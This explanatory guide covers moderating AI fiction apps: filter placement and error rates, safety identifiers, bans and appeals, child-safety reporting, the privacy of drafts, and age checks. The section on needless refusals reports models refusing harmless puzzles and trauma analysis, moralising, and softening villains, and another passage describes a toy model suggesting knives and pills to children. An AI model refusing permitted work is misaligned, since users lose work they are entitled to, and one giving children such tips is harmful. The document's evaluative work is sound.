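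The data also can't show whether existing apps switched models or new apps arrived. It excludes apps that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the roleplay label is too broad to show which kinds of story changed models. OpenRouter could test the argument by comparing roleplay with a use that content rules seldom affect, such as programming. If open-weight models gained about as much there, price and quality would be the more likely explanation. A better test would follow individual apps before and after a provider changed a rule, and compare them with similar apps the rule didn't affect.

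An app can move to an open-weight model and still filter the model's replies, as AI Dungeon does. But a provider that hosts the model can check an app whose developer has no interest in doing so, and that protection is lost when the developer runs its own model. Strict rules on lawful fiction probably cause some apps to switch, though the evidence doesn't show that they caused most of the switches. A provider considering a ban on adult fiction should therefore ask the developers it would lose what filter they plan to use next.

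## Filtering story text and measuring the errors

A developer has to decide which text to filter and how many errors to accept. If prohibited text is rare enough, even a filter with a high accuracy rate will be wrong about most of the stories it flags.

### Where a filter can sit

An input filter reads the user's text before the model answers. It can stop a prohibited request early, but it can't catch prohibited content that the model introduces. An output filter can catch that content because it reads the model's reply, but the app has to hold the reply back until the check finishes. The model provider or the app maker can run either filter.

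A filter can also read the whole story so far. Suppose turn 3 gives a character's age and turn 30 is a love scene that mentions only names. A filter that reads only turn 30 cannot apply a rule about age. Two open-weight filters, Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard, can take earlier turns into account, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026).

If each turn adds 200 words, checking forty turns one at a time means reading 8,000 words, while rereading the full story at every turn means reading 164,000. A developer could check each turn alone and the full story every tenth turn, which comes to 28,000 words, but a problem could then go unnoticed for up to nine turns. A whole-story filter can also repeat its mistakes, because a harmless passage that it wrongly flags in turn 5 is still in the text it checks in turn 6.

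### The tools that providers offer

OpenAI's Moderation API is a free service that scores text for 13 kinds of harm, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer can request the scores together with a model's reply. The scores don't change the reply, so the developer's software has to do any blocking. If the app shows the reply as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the last word. OpenAI warns that the check can also fail and return an error, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether the app may show an unchecked reply.

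One of the 13 categories covers sexual content that includes anyone under 18. This category works only on text, so an app that illustrates its stories needs another tool for the pictures. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says the Moderation API is no substitute for dedicated detection of child sexual abuse material. Much of the dedicated software checks images and videos, but the guide also lists a product from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, that looks for signs of exploitation in text.

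OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well its moderation service separates harmful from harmless text. The score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught, across all possible thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 1. The service scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.872 on sexual content involving minors and 0.673 on self-harm instructions. OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024 on public data and doesn't describe any of it as fiction. The scores depend on how common violations are in the test data, so a developer can't use them to predict errors in an app where violations are rare.

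A developer who wants different categories can use gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in October 2025. The developer writes a policy in plain language, and the model applies it to a message, a reply or a full conversation and gives a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy. A fiction app could therefore allow battlefield wounds and forbid usable poison recipes without training a model.

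OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model matched the correct labels on 46.3% of items in an internal test. The model had to be right under several policies at once, so this score is lower than its accuracy on a single policy. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent mistakes, would score only 48%. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on every message.

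The Gemini API has five adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. All five have been off by default since Gemini 2.5. A developer who doesn't change the settings gets only the model's own training and the fixed protections, including those for child safety, that nobody can switch off.

The thresholds can also be misleading. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the API blocks text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. A description of a punch could therefore trigger the filter more readily than a description of a slashing. Google's cloud version of the service considers both likelihood and severity by default.

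The provider can also run filters that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that run alongside a conversation on Claude.ai, each built to detect one type of harm. If a provider runs such classifiers on requests from a developer's app, the developer may see only that a request failed.

### Why fiction is hard to filter

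Novelists rarely state a character's age. They mention a school year, a driving test or a grandchild, and the reader infers the age. A filter has to make the same inference, sometimes from clues twenty turns apart. In fantasy, it also has to handle characters who are 300 years old but presented as children.

Narrators also lie. A con man may call himself a surgeon, and a character may claim to be older than the plot allows. The user may also use the narrator to deceive the filter. A filter that treats every statement as true will block some acceptable text and allow some harmful text.

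Fiction can depict an act without endorsing it and still use the same words as an endorsement. A murderer's confession has to sound like something a murderer would say, and the story may not express disapproval until many turns later, if at all. OpenAI's violence category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, so a detective story may be correctly flagged just because a character has died. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. A model's refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

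### Error rates when violations are rare

If one turn in 10,000 at the example app is prohibited, 200 of its 2 million daily turns break the rules and the other 1,999,800 are permitted. A filter that catches 95% of violations finds 190 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the permitted turns, it flags 19,998 harmless passages.

The filter therefore raises 20,188 flags a day, of which fewer than 1% are correct. Reading them all, at half a minute each, would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. For half of its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 permitted turns.

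If mistakes fall at random, an innocent user who takes 40 turns in a day has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of being flagged at least once. In practice, mistakes probably cluster in particular stories. If they came in runs of ten, they would affect about 2,000 users a day, or 4%, but each of those users would lose ten turns in a row. A horror writer might lose most of an evening's work, while a writer of village mysteries might never notice the filter.

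Many real filters also have false-positive rates above 1%. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured how often several of them wrongly flagged safe social-media text. On Reddit text, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety averaged 2.1%, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 8.7%, and the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 45%. Fiction differs from social-media posts, but there is little reason to expect filters to make fewer errors on it. At 8.7%, the example app would have about 174,000 false positives a day.

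### Adding a second filter

Suppose the developer adds a second filter that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of permitted turns. The app can block a turn when either filter flags it, or only when both do. The table shows the results if the two filters make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Violations caught, of 200 | Permitted turns flagged | Flags that are right | Innocent user's daily chance of a flag |
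|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 190 | 19,998 | 0.9% | 33% |
| Second filter alone | 180 | 39,996 | 0.4% | 55% |
| Block if either flags | 199 | 59,594 | 0.3% | 70% |
| Block only if both flag | 171 | 400 | 30% | 0.8% |

Blocking text that either filter flags lets only one violation through a day but interrupts most innocent users. Blocking only text that both filters flag nearly eliminates those interruptions but lets 29 violations through.

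It is optimistic to assume that the two filters' errors are independent, because filters are often trained on similar examples and react to the same words. If neither has the information that a character is 40, both may misclassify the same scene. Suppose the second filter repeats half of the first one's mistakes. Requiring both to agree would then flag 9,999 permitted turns instead of 400, and fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. Blocking a turn when either filter flags it would miss five violations a day instead of one.

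*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three filters on the same sentences. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.604 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), while Llama Guard was the outlier. Kappa also counts cases where both filters are right, so it doesn't measure shared mistakes directly, but this much agreement is a good reason not to assume the filters' mistakes are independent. A developer should run both filters on the same test stories and count the mistakes they share.

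The better rule depends on how much a block disrupts the user. For sexual content involving minors, blocking when either filter flags the text makes sense if the app can quietly request another reply, as AI Dungeon does, because the user then loses a few seconds. For violence in an adult war story, the developer should block only when both filters flag the text, or leave the violence filter off. No developer should treat a single flag as proof that a user did something wrong.

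Running the filters in sequence takes less computation because the second reads only the text that the first flags. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out text in areas such as self-harm, then has a slower reasoning model review it. A turn fails only if both stages flag it, as under the "both" rule. If the first stage caught 99% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of permitted turns, the second would read about 100,000 turns a day instead of 2 million. If the second stage caught 95% of the violations it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the app would stop 188 violations and about 1,000 permitted turns a day. The second stage gets the hardest cases, though, so its error rate would probably be higher than on ordinary text.

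### How often filters flag fiction

Automated tools flag fiction far more often than other text. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) covers 573,453 English-language conversations between people and OpenAI models, held through a free research website in 2023 and 2024. A language model identified the fiction, and the researchers checked its results against 300 conversations they had labelled by hand. About 34% of the conversations involved fiction. Of those, 35% carried an automatic "toxic" label, compared with about 7% of the rest.

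The label applied to a whole conversation if either of two classifiers flagged a single turn, which is the most sensitive form of the "either" rule. The data doesn't show how many labels were wrong. Sexually explicit material made up 27% of the fiction, and 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, so a few people's tastes heavily influence the figures. The figures still show that an error rate measured on ordinary chat is a poor guide to the error rate on a fiction app.

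In *Beyond Her* (2026), Deng, Xie and colleagues had 102 adults talk to role-play characters for a week on a platform that ran on GPT-4.1. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged about 17% of the 17,305 exchanges, and two of the researchers checked the flagged cases. Violence and harassment made up nearly 97% of the flags, and only 23 exchanges were flagged as sexual. Participants with low scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety had the highest flag rate, at 24%, so a flag in role-play is weak evidence that the user is unwell.

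About one exchange in ten was flagged for violence. If the example app had the same rate and blocked every flagged turn, it would lose about 190,000 turns a day, many of them ordinary sword fights. The filter could apply its definition of violence correctly every time and still be useless for an adventure game.

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) used Llama Guard 4 to judge simulated characters' lines, along with the turns that came before. The filter flagged fewer than 0.7% of lines as unsafe, even from immoral characters. We can't attribute the gap between 17% and 0.7% to context alone, because the experiments used different filters, definitions of harm and text. Real users may also push a scene further than simulated ones. For these reasons, a developer would mislead people by quoting either figure as the flag rate for role-play.

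A filter may not follow the custom policy it is given. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes applied broad ideas of safety instead of the specific criterion they received. Some models blocked requests merely for mentioning a harmful procedure.

Adding examples to a moderation policy can increase false positives. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of random posts. Google's Gemma 3 flagged 28% of them with one kind of example in its instructions and 55% with another. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% throughout. These were social-media posts, but a developer who adds examples to a fiction policy should check whether false positives have increased.

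### Needless refusals and softened villains

A model can also refuse harmless fiction when the developer's filter doesn't block it. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested more than 30 AI models on tasks for designing interactive stories, such as dialogue, puzzles and complete games. Safety filters flagged four harmless prompts to Claude Fable 5, including two puzzles and a rule system, as dangerous cyber content and blocked them, even after several retries. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

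Some refusals were unrelated to harm. When asked about a game character's childhood fear of bananas, one model replied that it didn't want to make things up. Training a model not to invent facts is sensible for most uses but interferes with fiction. Koenitz and colleagues solved this by telling the models that they were narrative designers, which a fiction app can do in its system prompt. The benchmark shows what kinds of harmless request can fail, but it wasn't designed to estimate how often refusals occur, so it gives no rate for fiction apps.

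Models can also mistake an account of violence for praise of it. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to analyse interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused an average of 44% of requests, most often because they classed the descriptions as too graphic, and sometimes because they would not discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence". The task was to analyse true accounts, so the rate can't be applied to novels, but models could easily make the same mistake when a survivor writes fiction.

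A refusal is easier to notice than a poorly played character. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play characters, using 800 characters from 325 scenes, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another language model deducted points whenever a line didn't fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Under the scoring formula, the gap between paragons and villains equals roughly one extra minor lapse per character.

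The largest drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, so the models had trouble with selfish characters, not only cruel ones. They often replaced subtle manipulation with plain aggression, so a user who wanted a charming traitor might get an openly hostile character instead.

Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training. Their results fit that explanation, because the models did worst on traits that the training discourages, such as deceitfulness. But villains made up only 2.6% of the portrayals in their full dataset. If villains are as rare in the text that models learn from, a shortage of examples could explain part of the drop. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) also found a trade-off between safe output and faithful portrayal. It proposed adjusting the balance to the risk created by each combination of character and question, which would be more precise than using one safety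 setting for every scene.

Models may also moralise. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted creative writing, found this more often on benign subjects than on sensitive ones, so a developer who tests only the app's most extreme scenes could miss it.

### A test plan for the example app

The developer should supply the permitted stories, because it knows what its users write. Fifty stories of forty turns each would give 2,000 turns, which would cost about $2 at a tenth of a cent per turn. Staff can write the stories, or users can donate them. Most should be typical of the app, and some should come close to breaking a rule, such as a romance between teachers at a school. At least two people should label each turn before seeing the filter's result. Gupta and colleagues agreed less about what was sexually explicit than about what was fiction, so some disagreement is normal.

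If the filter wrongly flags 20 of the 2,000 turns, the measured rate is 1% and the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. The real uncertainty is greater because turns from the same story resemble each other, so adding more stories would reduce it more than making the stories longer.

The developer shouldn't write the prohibited test stories about minors. Creating them could be a crime in some countries, and OpenAI tells developers never to submit known abuse material to its services. The provider should measure the miss rate, with legal advice and specialist help, and publish a figure for fiction. If its filter missed 10 of 200 violations, the true miss rate would probably be between 3% and 9%. Sampling live traffic wouldn't give this figure, because the example app's 10 daily misses are hidden among nearly 2 million unflagged turns, and a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain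 none. The developer can still test a lawful category, such as violence, at a strict setting to confirm that its filter is connected.

A script that counts refusals by searching for stock phrases will undercount them in a new model and make it look more permissive than it is. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals used the same sentence, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. People should read a sample of the responses, and compare scenes from the old and new models without knowing which is which, to check whether villains have become less menacing.

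*RoleFUZZER* (2026) grades a role-playing model by turning each of the model's instructions into descriptions of a clear breach, a partial deviation and full adherence. One test character is an undead king who must stay in character during ordinary fictional conflict but respond at once if the player asks to stop, reports real distress or says they are under 18. The three grades are useful because a pass-or-fail test would treat a brief slip out of character the same as ignoring someone in distress.

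| What to test | Who supplies the stories | Who sets the threshold | Who retests, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sexual content about minors | Provider, with specialist help | Provider | Provider, when the filter or model changes |
| Permitted stories wrongly blocked | Developer | Provider for fixed rules; developer for adjustable filters | Both, when the filter, model or system prompt changes |
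| Refused or softened scenes | Developer | Developer, within the provider's rules | Developer, when the model or system prompt changes |
| Real distress or a stated age in mid-story | Developer, with expert advice | Developer, at least as strictly as the provider requires | Developer, after any of these changes |
| A filter that fails or returns an error | Developer | Developer | Developer, before launch and after software updates |

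Before running the test, each company should write down the error rate it will accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever rate the test shows. The developer might allow one wrongly blocked turn in 1,000, which is still 2,000 turns a day.

The company that makes a change should retest its own part, but only the developer can test the finished app. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that developers may need to recalibrate thresholds based on its scores. According to OpenAI's API reference, a developer can instead request the dated September 2024 version and move to a newer one after testing it. Google's *Safety and content filters* says that its cloud service does not change the adjustable filters for a model it has already released, but may change them for the next one.

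A developer needs to retest the filter when the story model changes. A new model may write longer fights or vaguer love scenes, so the old threshold may block too much or too little. Before switching, the developer should run the same stories through the old and new models, and through any backup model. The test stories need to be ready beforehand because the developer may have only a few days to react to an update.

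## Tracing misuse, reading private stories and cutting off access

A provider can check an app before it launches, or monitor what the app's users send afterwards. OpenAI started with pre-launch checks and replaced them with monitoring during 2022.

### From approving apps to monitoring them

In 2021, OpenAI reviewed GPT-3 apps before they opened to the public. On its review form, OpenAI asked who the users would be, how much text they could enter and what safeguards the app had, such as filters or human checks. Developers also had to send a video of each feature, at most two minutes long, showing at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically answered within two business days.

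OpenAI had good reason to be careful about which apps it admitted, because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful use from acceptable use. It gave that limitation as its grounds for banning adult content from its service in November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

According to the changelog in OpenAI's usage policies, the company mostly added rules in 2021, including detailed requirements for particular kinds of app in March and content guidelines in November. In June 2022, it sorted apps into categories with matching requirements. It stopped making developers wait for approval that October and dropped registration in November. On the form for developers who no longer had to wait, OpenAI still asked for a short recording of the app and made them confirm that they were sending an ID for each end user, which let it trace misuse after launch.

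In an announcement quoted by a developer in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI said it expected monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble at the start. Developers in another thread, *New Open AI App Review Process*, called the October change a kind of self-assessment. They could launch at once but might lose their investment if OpenAI later decided their app broke a rule.

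Monitoring can find things that a review would miss. At half a minute per story turn, a two-minute video shows four turns, while the example app produces 2 million a day. But monitoring examines what users write, whereas a review examines the developer's product. The change saved developers a wait of a few days and made their users' stories the main evidence of whether an app followed the rules.

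### How a safety identifier works

A safety identifier is a fixed code for each end user, which the developer sends so the provider can trace misuse without learning the user's name. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. To create one, the developer hashes the user's email address or account number, running it through a function that always turns the same input into the same code and is hard to reverse. The app then attaches the code to every request. An app that illustrates its stories has to send the same code separately with each image request.

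Suppose one of the example app's 50,000 users keeps asking a fictional chemist for working instructions to make a dangerous substance. OpenAI's software sorts requests by risk and may first hold back the reply while it runs more checks, so the user waits a little longer or gets nothing. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has violated its policy, it blocks the user's code. Every later request with that code then returns an error, but the other 49,999 users can keep writing.

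The developer can then receive a notice about that code. OpenAI's technical reference *Safety* classes these notices as warnings or deactivations. The developer looks up the account in its own database and decides what else to do. It also has to stop the blocked person from opening a new account.

Without identifiers, OpenAI can see only that the requests came from the developer. If the requests repeatedly cross its risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the developer's access to the model for all 50,000 users. The example app would send 14 million turns in that week, and the developer would have to search them for the user responsible. An app that encrypts private stories against its own staff, as AI Dungeon does, might be unable to search them. With an identifier, the developer can find the account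 without opening any stories.

OpenAI currently describes these individual blocks as a response to suspicious biological or chemical activity. Under similar rules for cybersecurity, it may temporarily cut off a whole organisation that sends no identifiers. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI can limit the action to one user, after human review and warnings. Most fiction has nothing to do with either subject, but OpenAI's child-safety guide also recommends identifiers because they reduce the chance that one person's misuse will disrupt everyone else.

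OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a thriller writer whom the software misjudged would lose access to OpenAI's models in that app indefinitely. After checking the account, the developer could offer a refund or a model from another provider.

Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches, so a hashed address can still identify a user. A random code that the developer stores in its own database is safer. Any stable code also lets the provider connect everything one person has written, which it could not easily do if the stories arrived unlabelled. This loss of privacy is necessary to act against one user instead of all of them, and it seems justified if the provider uses the connection only to investigate misuse.

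Intermediaries can pass the codes on to model providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that lets OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta see which of a developer's users sent a request. A developer who buys through another intermediary should check that it also passes the codes on, or they may never reach the provider.

### What can happen after a flag

A flag can lead to anything from a missing paragraph to a police investigation. The table shows who can take each step. Normally only the developer can contact the app's users, so it has to do nearly all the explaining.

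| Step | Who can take it | Who should tell the user | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the turn | Whichever company runs the filter | Developer, on the screen | The company that runs the filter |
| Warn | Provider warns the developer; developer warns the user | Developer | The company that sent the warning |
| Send to human review | Each company, for the copy it holds | Developer, before the first story | Nobody can undo the reading |
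| Suspend the user | Developer closes the account; provider blocks the identifier | Developer | Developer for the account; at OpenAI, currently nobody for the identifier |
| Suspend the app | Provider or intermediary | Developer, once it receives notice | The company that suspended the app |
| Report to the authorities | Each company, for what it finds | Developer, but only after legal advice | No ordinary appeal, so a person should check first |

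OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it notifies a developer whose users try to generate or upload sexual content about children, and gives the developer a chance to ban those users. If the developer fails to deal with a persistent pattern, OpenAI bans the developer.

This sequence is fair because it spares an app whose developer responds, but OpenAI does not say how many incidents make a pattern or how quickly the developer must act. If five of the example app's users broke the rule each day, the developer could receive about 150 notices a month even if it banned each user promptly. The developer should keep a dated record of each ban to show that it is responding.

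Appeal routes depend on who has a contract with whom, so the app's user may be able to appeal only to the developer. When OpenAI temporarily suspends access, it emails the appeal link to its own customer. To contest a repeated mistaken block in cybersecurity or biology, a customer has to send OpenAI the exact safety message, the model, the time and the request ID. A novelist using the example app would know, at most, roughly when the story stopped. The developer therefore has to save the request IDs, appeal on the user's behalf and tell the user which company made the decision.

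Even the developer may not learn the reason for a warning or deactivation. According to OpenAI's technical reference, the field that gives it can be empty. One programmer complained in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* that OpenAI's answer to an appeal identified neither the request that had caused a warning nor the rule it broke. One complaint about a coding product doesn't show how often this happens. But a fiction developer who received that answer could not tell a writer which scene to change, or judge whether the app's system prompt had caused the problem.

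### Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 52,000 appeals (about 3.6% of bans) and overturned 1,700 bans (about 3.3% of appeals).

Anthropic may have wrongly banned more accounts than the 1,700 it reinstated. If it had wrongly banned the people who didn't appeal as often as it reversed the bans of those who did, there would have been about 47,000 wrongful bans. That figure could be too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and many banned accounts may belong to spammers, or too low, if reviewers rejected valid appeals. The totals also combine different periods, since Anthropic may have decided some appeals months after the ban.

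For a fiction app, the more serious limit is that Anthropic's ban figures do not separate its own products from apps that other companies built on its models. Anthropic also does not break the bans down by reason. If a developer banned a user after a warning from Anthropic, the figures would probably not include that user, who had no Anthropic account. A developer choosing a supplier would learn more from the number of apps suspended, the reasons, the notice given and the share of suspensions reversed.

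In those six months, Anthropic also sent 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child abuse material. Anthropic says it uses hash-matching and classifiers to look for abuse material among uploads to its own services, so this total is a poor measure of how often anyone reports a written story.

### FoloToy's short suspension

Outsiders may learn little about a suspension, as when OpenAI cut off FoloToy's talking bear in November 2025. PIRG published its findings about the bear on November 13. According to Futurism, OpenAI confirmed the suspension that Friday, and FoloToy, which had first promised to withdraw only the bear, then withdrew all its products. FoloToy also announced a safety audit of its whole range.

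The audit took about a week. Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reported that the bear was on sale again by November 28. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that the website where customers choose the bear's AI offered two of OpenAI's newest models. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension. AFP found that FoloToy's site named a different source, the Coze platform, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. So it isn't clear whether OpenAI restored FoloToy's access, or what it required if it did.

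The suspension put strong pressure on FoloToy, but OpenAI could withdraw only its own models. Landymore reports that the bear's sexual answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the tips on finding knives, pills and matches came in tests with a model from Mistral, a French provider. FoloToy later chose to quote in its publicity a follow-up test in which PIRG called the product "better behaved". That phrase doesn't show how much of any improvement came from new safeguards and how much from a new model.

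A review before launch might have helped here. OpenAI would at least have learned from the form it used in 2021 that its customer was making a toy for children, and a video demonstration of the toy responding to an inappropriate question might have exposed the problem. Reviewing every app this closely would be slow, but a provider could require the demonstration only for children's products. It could also publish what a suspended developer must fix and who will test the repair. Otherwise, other developers can't learn from the case and parents can't tell whether anyone has checked the toy.

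### What American companies must report

A US-based platform must report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC only when it has actual knowledge of the material, as Anthropic explains in its guidance for developers. This duty does not by itself require a company to search private stories.

A purely written story, even an obscene one, probably does not trigger this duty on its own, because the duty mainly concerns child pornography offences, which require a visual depiction. Pictures that an app adds to its stories could trigger it.

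Text can also be evidence of a real crime. Since 2024, the reporting law has covered apparent child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity. If a user stops writing about characters and describes contact with an actual child, the duty to report applies even if the user calls the conversation a story. Immediate danger should also be reported to the police or emergency services, as OpenAI advises.

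OpenAI bans users who try to make its models write fiction placing minors in sexual or abusive situations, and says it reports them to NCMEC when apparent abuse material is involved. A user can therefore lose an account over a story that OpenAI has no legal duty to report. A company may also choose to report more than the law requires, which is a reason for the app's terms to say so.

Developers should not send these reports automatically whenever an ordinary filter raises a flag. The filter in the earlier calculation raised 20,188 flags a day, and fewer than 1% were correct. Forwarding them all would send NCMEC about 3.7 million reports in six months, more than 700 times the number of items Anthropic reported in the second half of 2025. Nearly all the reports would concern innocent users, and investigators would have to search through them for the serious cases.

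OpenAI's child-safety guide recommends that developers register with NCMEC in advance and decide who reviews a case, who can authorise a report and how to escalate an emergency. Reports are more useful if they include details such as internet addresses and device IDs, which the developer usually has and the model provider often does not. A provider that finds the material first may be able to give investigators little more than the app's name and a code, so the developer has to keep the records that connect the code to a person.

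### Project December and the privacy of drafts

A developer can also refuse to monitor its users. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, ran Project December, a website where people paid to talk with characters generated by GPT-3. Users could create a character by writing an introductory paragraph and one sample line of speech. One man simulated his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier.

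The San Francisco Chronicle told that story in 2021. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, and within days of the article OpenAI raised the concern that users could make their characters racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Rohrer said in a podcast interview published by CodeNewbie that OpenAI wanted him to record all conversations and flag some of them. He refused, calling this a gross violation of privacy. NDTV (2021) reported that on September 1 he posted the email in which OpenAI ended his access. The site's main character ran on weaker models for a while, and then Rohrer shut it down. These accounts rely on Rohrer, since OpenAI did not respond to The Register, which first reported the dispute.

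Rohrer argued that nobody should police what adults type into their own computers, but the conversations went to OpenAI's computers, which generated half of each one. His refusal prevented a second record, attached to customers' accounts and held by a one-person business, though it could not keep the text from OpenAI. The leaks at AI Dungeon that same year show why users might not want such a record.

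The refusal also had a drawback. Rohrer said OpenAI worried, among other things, that a depressed user might ask a character about suicide and be encouraged. He called that example horrible but thought such harms were tangential. They seem less tangential on a site where a grieving man could talk to an imitation of the person he had lost. Software could have addressed the risk without recording every conversation, by checking each exchange and saving only the passages that suggested danger.

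Rohrer knew what OpenAI wanted and could refuse, but a writer using the example app may see a draft marked "private" and know nothing about the model provider. Even if the writer deletes the draft, a copy may remain in the provider's logs.

OpenAI says that in child-safety cases, people review text only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse, and that only trained experts on the responsible teams have access. This is much better than letting staff browse, but it protects fiction writers less than most other users, because filters flag fiction so often. If a classifier flags the 30th turn of a story with 200 words per turn, the reviewer may receive all 6,000 words so far to judge one sentence.

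The reviewer may need many of those words, for instance to learn a character's age. A strict rule against reading earlier turns would protect the writer's privacy but increase the risk of a wrongful ban. A reasonable compromise is to show the flagged passage first, let the reviewer open more only if the decision depends on it, and log each time they do.

OpenAI has found users who uploaded child abuse material as part of a fictional roleplay, which is evidence that some people use fiction to hide real crimes. This is a strong reason to check uploads, even in private stories, but a weaker reason for staff to read drafts in a text-only app, where such uploads are impossible. Monitoring of text-only drafts should focus on material the fixed rules forbid and signs that someone outside the story is in danger.

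Only one of the two companies needs to monitor drafts routinely, and the provider's software is better suited to it because the provider already receives the text and can compare it with requests from many apps. The developer's staff can leave private stories unread unless the user asks for help or a notice from the provider gives them a specific reason to look. Rohrer's users would have kept most of their privacy under this arrangement, though not from OpenAI.

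The developer should explain who receives, keeps and may read the story before the user's first turn, not in a policy that the user has to look for. An app using OpenAI's default settings could show this notice: "OpenAI's computers receive your story and write the replies. OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days, even if you delete yours. Its staff may read passages that its software flags." Someone writing about their own abuse could then decide to draft that chapter in a word processor. If the app changes supplier, the developer has to update the notice.

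## Protecting minors and readers in distress

An app has to respond properly when a child or an adult in crisis is writing a private story, even if its staff never read private stories. Neither the app's developer nor the model provider can do this alone. The developer knows more about the user, but the model writes the reply within seconds, often with only the story as context.

It is hard to tell from a story who is writing it. "I'm fifteen and I hate it here" could be a teenager's complaint or the first line of a forty-year-old's novel. The app's developer can help by putting the user's age group in the system prompt. If the model ignores it, the developer can only filter the reply or change models.

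### Establishing a user's age

The cheapest method is to ask for a date of birth. This collects very little information, but a child can simply lie.

An identity document is harder to fake, though a child can borrow one and some adults don't have one. It also links a reader's legal name to private fiction, unless an outside service does the check. For ChatGPT, OpenAI uses an outside service called Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. A fiction app needs only a yes or no on whether the reader is over 18.

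A company can also estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals ChatGPT uses, including how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how their usage changes over time and their stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as under 18, and an adult misclassified this way can correct the mistake through Persona.

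The system misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in early 2026 that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version, some of whom thought proving their age invaded their privacy. Biometric Update objected that this kind of estimate depends on collecting ever more data about how people use the product.

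Age estimates are probably less reliable on a fiction app. ChatGPT's system may consider the general topics a person discusses, so it could mistake an adult who writes school stories for a minor. A new account also has no history to analyse, so a child could read a lot of adult fiction before the system had enough evidence.

| Method | Main errors | Privacy cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
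| Declared date of birth | Children can lie | Low | Developer or app store |
| Identity document | Children can borrow one; some adults have none | High, but lower if an outside service checks and deletes it | Developer, usually through a checking service |
| Selfie | Hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old | An image of the user's face | Developer, usually through a checking service |
| Estimate from behaviour | Mistakes in both directions, especially for new accounts | Continuous analysis of how the person uses the app | Developer; provider only if it can link one user's requests |

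A developer can combine these methods. Suppose 2,000 of the example app's 50,000 users are under 18. An estimator that misses 12% of them leaves 240 minors using the app as adults. If it also misclassifies 5% of the 48,000 adults, it flags 2,400 adults and 1,760 minors, so most of the people it flags are adults. Sending only those 4,160 people to a 50-cent check would cost $2,080, compared with $25,000 for checking everyone.

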